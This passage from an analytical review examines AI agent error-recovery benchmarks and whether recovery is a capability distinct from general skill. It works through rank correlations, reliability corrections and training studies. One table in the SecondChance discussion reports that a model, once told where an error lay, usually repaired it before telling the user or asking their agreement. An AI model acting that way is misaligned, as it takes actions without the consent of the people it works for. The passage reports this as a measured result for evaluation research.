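Other results suggest that recovery is mostly general skill. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks in which several tool calls can run at once. The model receives a partly executed plan containing an error, such as a wrong parameter, a timeout or a missing link between two steps, and must write a diagnosis and a revised plan. The 10,626 cases include errors from real runs and errors the researchers inserted. Each answer gets a score out of 100 for plan structure, diagnosis and replanning, and a language model awards most of the points.

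Average scores on the easier cases range from 41 to 69. Guan and colleagues report that larger models do much better and take this as a sign that the benchmark captures differences in capability. The simplest reading of the pattern is that recovery is nothing more than general skill, though they don't argue this.

Their results support general skill as the explanation better than they support size. Qwen3.5-122B scored 68 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 56, as expected if size mattered. But the 9B model also beat the older Qwen3-32B by nine points, and the two sizes of DeepSeek-V4 scored within half a point of each other. Newer models tend to be better overall, whatever their size.

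Four tests can help to decide between these views:

| Test | What passing it requires | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Models' recovery scores differ from what their ordinary scores predict | Passed in several studies |
| Noise | The difference is too large to come from chance or imprecise scores | Not yet run with enough models |
| Agreement | Different measures of recovery rank models alike, for reasons other than general skill | Failed on small samples; not yet run with general skill removed |
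| Training | Training improves recovery and leaves ordinary performance unchanged | Failed in CUA-Recovery, though the test may be too strict |

### Recovery scores that differ from ordinary scores

Recovery can be shown to be a separate capability only if the agents that do best on clean runs are not the ones that recover best, or at least if the gaps between agents differ. A fall in the average score doesn't show this. If a class averages 84% on one exam and 47% on another, the second exam is harder, but the same students may come top in both. The gap that Sah and colleagues found between clean and conditional rates is also a difference in averages.

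Letta's result does meet that standard. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place on fresh starts to third in recovery, while GPT-5 rose from fourth to first. o4-mini, which came last on fresh starts, did much better than GPT-4.1 in recovery. Letta published no correlation, but these facts leave only six possible combinations of rankings, for which the rank correlation between fresh and recovery scores lies between −0.6 and 0.1 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones). However, the comparison is weakened because the fresh scores may include easier tasks than the recovery scores do.

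SecondChance avoids that problem because every model starts from the same errors. In the 54 repeated runs on customer-service errors, GPT-6.1-sol finished the task more often than GPT-5.5 (50 runs to 36) and corrected the error more often (27 to 0). Because GPT-6.1-sol led on both measures, a sceptic could say that correcting an error is just harder than finishing the task, so the weaker model fails at it completely.

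A rough calculation tests that explanation. GPT-6.1-sol's odds of finishing were 50 to 4 (12.5) and GPT-5.5's were 36 to 18 (2), a ratio of 6.25. GPT-6.1-sol's odds of correcting the error were even. If one underlying skill produced both results and the same ratio held, GPT-5.5 would correct about 14% of the errors, or about seven in 54 runs. It corrected none, so the gap in correction is larger than the gap in finishing would predict. But the 54 runs come from 14 tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 54 independent runs would.

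Another pair of models in the same benchmark differs more sharply in recovery. Dokme and colleagues ran every model once on each of the 38 errors from these tasks. GPT-6.1-sol finished the task in 18 runs and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 17, yet GPT-6.1-sol corrected nine errors and Qwen corrected none. Both models started from a broken state, however, so their finishing rates are an imperfect measure of general skill.

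Inattention alone does not explain why GPT-5.5 failed to correct errors. It corrected none when told that an earlier action was a mistake, and one when also told where the mistake was. When given a repair plan, it corrected 29 of 54. On 19 errors from BFCL, a benchmark of scripted requests, GPT-5.5 with the plan made 39 corrections in 57 runs, compared with 42 for GPT-6.1-sol. Much of the difference between the two models therefore lies in deciding how to fix an error, and less in carrying out a given plan.

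The agents in CUA-Recovery also separate, but only on one of two measures. The averages in this table cover the six points, from 0 to 25 steps after the error, at which Hu and colleagues restarted each agent on its own failures:

| Agent | Clean tasks completed (MyPCBench) | Errors noticed | Tasks completed after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 24% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 28% | 3% |
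| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 13% | 12% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 28% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 20% | 0.2% |

In both columns of completed tasks, a task counts if the agent succeeds at least once in three attempts. Kimi-K3 completed thirteen times as many clean tasks as OpenCUA-72B but noticed fewer of its own errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that clean performance doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will notice an error. Across the six agents, the rank correlation between clean completion and noticing is 0.37.

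Completion after an error correlates with clean completion at 0.83. Kimi-K3 beats OpenCUA-72B by a wide margin on completion after an error, but the comparison is uneven because each agent faced its own errors, and Kimi-K3's may have been harder to notice.

One comparison in CUA-Recovery does hold the states fixed. ReRail-35B-A3B, a model Hu and colleagues had trained on recoveries, took over Kimi-K3's failed runs. ReRail completes only 24.5% of the clean tasks, compared with Kimi-K3's 66.9%, but starting right after the error, it completed 16.6% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. ReRail still led when the takeover came five or ten steps after the error, but not from 15 steps on.

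The selection of states favours ReRail, which weakens this reversal as evidence that recovery is a distinct capability. Suppose that two agents each complete half of all tasks, with no link between which halves. If both are then given the tasks that agent A failed, agent B will complete about half of them, while A will repeat many of its failures. The states in this comparison come only from runs that Kimi-K3 failed, so ReRail had the same advantage as agent B. On partial credit, Kimi-K3 stayed ahead at every point.

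### Noise and small samples

With only a handful of models, clean and recovery scores may diverge by chance. If five models produced a correlation of 0.1 between the two scores, the highest value compatible with Letta's rankings, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.86 to 0.90. This interval comes from Fisher's transformation, tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)), where r is the correlation and n is the number of models. The data would therefore be consistent with either a strong positive or a strong negative relation.

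The rankings allow a correlation as low as −0.6, but even then the interval would extend up to 0.60. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of −0.6 or lower 17.5% of the time (21 of the 120 possible orders). These intervals are rough for ranks and for samples this small, but five models would be too few to be informative even with a better method. For the correlation of 0.37 between clean completion and noticing in CUA-Recovery, the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.91.

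Imprecise scores cause a second problem, which more models won't solve. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences and would reappear in a repeat of the test. Random error in either score pulls the correlation between them towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If the clean score has a reliability of 0.9 and the recovery score 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.6 ÷ √0.45, or about 0.89. A researcher who saw only the observed value might report that recovery is largely separate, when the two abilities are nearly the same. Even if the two abilities were identical, the observed correlation would average only 0.67.

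A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for recovery scores because successes are rare. On a recovery test with 70 tasks and a mean success rate of 11%, about the same as in Recovery-Bench, chance alone gives each model's score a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. If the models' true success rates also have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, half of the variance in the scores is noise.

Recovery scores can be more reliable than this. In GraceBench, the test of phone apps, models ranked in much the same order by return rate on different halves of the tasks, but each model had to recover from its own errors.

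Studies of ordinary benchmarks give some idea of how much separation to expect. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why models' scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' results on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

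Earlier results were weaker but pointed the same way. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) attributed 65.6% of the variation on 12 tests to a general factor. A single factor didn't fit the data well, so the researchers added a smaller, more specific one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.56 in one earlier study and 0.73 in another.

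If one factor explains 75% of the variation, a typical benchmark correlates with the factor at √0.75, or 0.87, and two typical benchmarks correlate with each other at about 0.75. A new recovery benchmark that measured no separate recovery skill would probably correlate with clean success at about that level, and noise would lower the observed figure. Showing that recovery is distinct therefore requires a correlation clearly below 0.75 after correcting for reliability.

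With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.1 would have an interval from about −0.27 to 0.44, which would rule out the 0.67 that identical abilities would produce in the example. The recovery studies with the strongest claims have tested two to six models. ParaRecover tested 16, but Guan and colleagues ran no clean versions of the tasks, so its results can't be used for this comparison. Across its 17 results (one model ran in two modes), the recovery score has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the share of tasks that succeeded after the replanning. Some of that agreement is automatic, because both measures come from the state with the error in it and finishing the task counts towards one of the 15 parts of the recovery score.

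### Whether measures of recovery agree

If recovery is one capability, a model that is good at it on one test should also be good at it on others. Agreement isn't enough by itself, because general skill would also make the same models do well on every test. The agreement has to survive when the researcher removes general skill, which a partial correlation does. For two recovery scores x and y and a general score g, it is

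r(x, y without g) = (r(x, y) − r(x, g) × r(y, g)) ÷ √((1 − r(x, g)²) × (1 − r(y, g)²))

If two recovery scores correlate at 0.7 and each correlates with general skill at 0.8, their partial correlation controlling for general skill is 0.06 ÷ 0.36, or 0.17, so general skill explains nearly all of their agreement. If each instead correlates with general skill at 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.6, so the scores share something besides general skill.

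*AGC-Bench* (2026) ran this kind of check for creativity. It tested 83 models in six creative domains and found one factor that explained 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after the researchers removed the part that fluid reasoning could explain. It was also stable when they dropped a domain and when they repeated the analysis 500 times on random sets of 60 models.

A sample of 18 models may be too small to show whether recovery is a separate capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared safety benchmarks with a measure of capability and found that one, AgentHarm, pointed in the opposite direction from the rest. The pattern held in seven of eight analyses that each left out one developer's models, and the researchers call the structure only suggestive.

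The published data on recovery are enough to compare agents' rankings but not to remove the effect of general skill, and the rankings agree poorly. In CUA-Recovery, the rank correlation between how many errors the six agents noticed and how many tasks they completed after an error is 0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most errors but came fourth in completion, while Kimi-K3 noticed the fewest and came second. Opus's completion rates come from very few states, so its completion rank is uncertain.

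The rankings of the six ToolMaze models tabulated earlier are only slightly more consistent across kinds of fault. The rank correlation between recovery rates is 0.54 for temporary and permanent error messages, 0.26 for temporary error messages and false data, and 0.14 for permanent error messages and false data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked first on all three kinds, as would be expected if they drew on a common skill, but the order of the other five models varied a great deal.

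ParaRecover splits recovery by stage instead of by fault. On the easier cases, GPT-5.2 scored highest in diagnosis, with 82 out of 100, but ranked eleventh of 17 in replanning, with 41. Guan and colleagues found that low scores were most common in replanning and that models were better at locating an error than at planning an efficient recovery from it.

Even for one model on one set of errors, the choice of rule can reverse the results. Under the main rule in SecondChance, the agent may tell the user about the error before or after correcting it. Dokme and colleagues also applied a stricter rule, which requires the agent to describe the error first and get the user's agreement. These are GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries in 54 runs:

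| Help given | Agent may tell the user afterwards | Agent must ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9 |
| Notice that an earlier action was a mistake | 27 | 7 |
| Location of the mistaken action | 32 | 2 |
| Repair plan | 44 | 43 |

As the model got more information about the error, it recovered more often under the main rule. Under the stricter rule, it recovered less often until the plan told it to ask. Once the model knew where the error was, it usually fixed the error before reporting it. An evaluator who cares about consent would conclude that telling the model the location made it worse.

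The evidence for the view that recovery belongs to the whole system comes mainly from faults at different moments. Sah and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four workflows where a fault could strike before a change to the outside system, halfway through it, or after it but before the confirmation arrived. For this experiment they added a fourth way of handling failed calls, in which the agent's software checks whether the change went through before it retries. The table gives conditional recovery rates:

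| When the fault strikes | Naive retry | Idempotency keys | Local log | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change | 43% | 46% | 46% | 75% |

If a failure occurs before the change, retrying is safe because nothing has happened yet, so the four methods do equally well. After the change, a blind retry may repeat it, and checking first helps a great deal. If the failure occurs halfway through, the system holds a partial result that a plain retry can't complete. Checking worked for these partial failures in only one workflow, the cloud service, where a public lookup showed that the new version already existed, so the agent could move on to switching users over to it.

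Each of the other three workflows had an obstacle that a check could not remove. In the code repository, a leftover lock file blocked every further command. The storage service didn't show the half-finished upload, and the database had created part of a table that its catalogue didn't list. An agent that sees such a problem still needs a permitted action to repair it.

Across all 12 test workflows, naive retry recovered in 78% of the pairs with a successful clean run when the fault came before the change, and in 21% when it came after. The gap is 57 points (95% interval 28 to 85). The gap was almost the same when the researchers compared only the cases common to both conditions (79% and 22%), so a change in which tasks counted doesn't explain it.

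Changing the tools made an even bigger difference. Idempotency keys had helped little in the main study because only three of the 12 servers recognised them. Sah and colleagues then made all 12 servers able to discard duplicates. With the same two models, the conditional recovery rate after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, and no duplicates occurred. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent called any tool, because the model's service returned an empty or invalid response.

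Recovery rates differed far less between the two models than between conditions. With naive retry after a lost confirmation, Gemini recovered in 21.1% of pairs and GLM in 21.9%. With keys on the original servers, the figures were 33.3% and 33.1%. To predict whether one of these agents would recover, it would help much more to know what the server does with duplicates than which model was running.

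However, models may still have a recovery skill of their own. A skill can be real even if average performance changes with the conditions, as long as the same people stay ahead. For example, pupils' reading scores drop when the text gets harder, but the better readers still score higher. Testing this for recovery would require comparing many models under each condition to see whether their ranking holds. Sah and colleagues had only two models, with similar clean success rates, and rates of 0% or 97% leave little or no room for models to differ.

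UndoBench's design also favours the system view. Its harness carries out the chosen retry method, so the software does much of the recovering and the model affects the outcome less than it would if it made the decisions itself. In SecondChance, the models made those decisions themselves and differed widely.

### Training recovery without changing the rest

If recovery is a separate capability, training should be able to improve it without improving ordinary performance. Hu and colleagues produced ReRail by training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries from 377 tasks. To create each recovery, they took a state after an agent's real error and had the same model continue with a hint about the mistake. If the attempt failed, they made the hint more specific, and if no attempt succeeded, they used a stronger model. After a program checked that the task was complete, they removed the hint so that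 the model would learn to find the error unprompted.

The training improved recovery. On states from the original model's own failures, the share of errors noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and average partial credit rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. Complete recoveries remained rare. Starting right after the error, ReRail completed 4.7% of the tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Neither model completed any when it took over 20 or more steps after the error.

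But recovery training also improved performance from a clean start. The share of tasks completed rose from 9.2% to 24.5% on MyPCBench, the source of the training workflows, and from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, a set of web tasks outside the training environment.

Hu and colleagues also trained a control model on successful runs of the same workflows, with the same amount of text, to see whether extra practice explained the gains:

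| Training data | Errors noticed | Clean tasks completed (MyPCBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

Training on successful runs raised noticing by 3.7 points and clean completion by 4.6, while training on recoveries raised both by 15.3. Hu and colleagues infer from the larger gains that the model learned to recover and did not merely get more practice in the same setting. That is a reasonable conclusion about which data work best, but comparing the two measures is more relevant to whether recovery is a separate capability. Each kind of training raised both measures by about the same amount, which is also what one would expect if they depended on the same skill.

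A separate recovery skill could also produce this result. Experimenters inject no faults in clean runs, but agents still make their own errors, and an agent that repairs more of them completes more tasks. In the simple two-parameter model, an agent that errs in 3% of steps and repairs nothing completes 16% of clean 60-step tasks. If training raises its repair probability to one half and leaves its error rate at 3%, it completes 40%.

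The plain test is therefore too strict for long tasks. A fairer version would count errors in clean runs before and after training. If the error rate per step stays the same and the share of errors repaired rises, the training has improved repair alone. Short tasks would also help, since agents rarely make errors on them and better repair can't add much. Hu and colleagues reported completion rates for the clean runs, but these can't separate the error rate from the share repaired.

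Guan and colleagues also trained a small model on recoveries, but without clean runs for comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B first on 4,924 good answers to ParaRecover cases, then on 3,187 pairs in which one answer scored much better than the other. The average score on the easier cases rose from 43.9 to 49.1. Because they had used the same scoring rules to select the training data, they also measured results that don't depend on the language-model judge. The share of tasks that succeeded after replanning rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, and the share of plans too malformed to run fell from 10.3% to 5.9%. Writing valid plans is useful with or without an error, so part of the gain is probably general planning skill.

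Other changes have affected recovery without affecting clean performance. In ToolMaze, warning Claude Sonnet 4.6 that tools might fail had this effect, but a warning can't teach a model a new skill, so the model must already have been able to recover. In UndoBench, agents succeeded in almost the same number of clean runs when all the servers discarded duplicates (762 of 960, compared with 759), but that change was made only to the servers, not to the agents.
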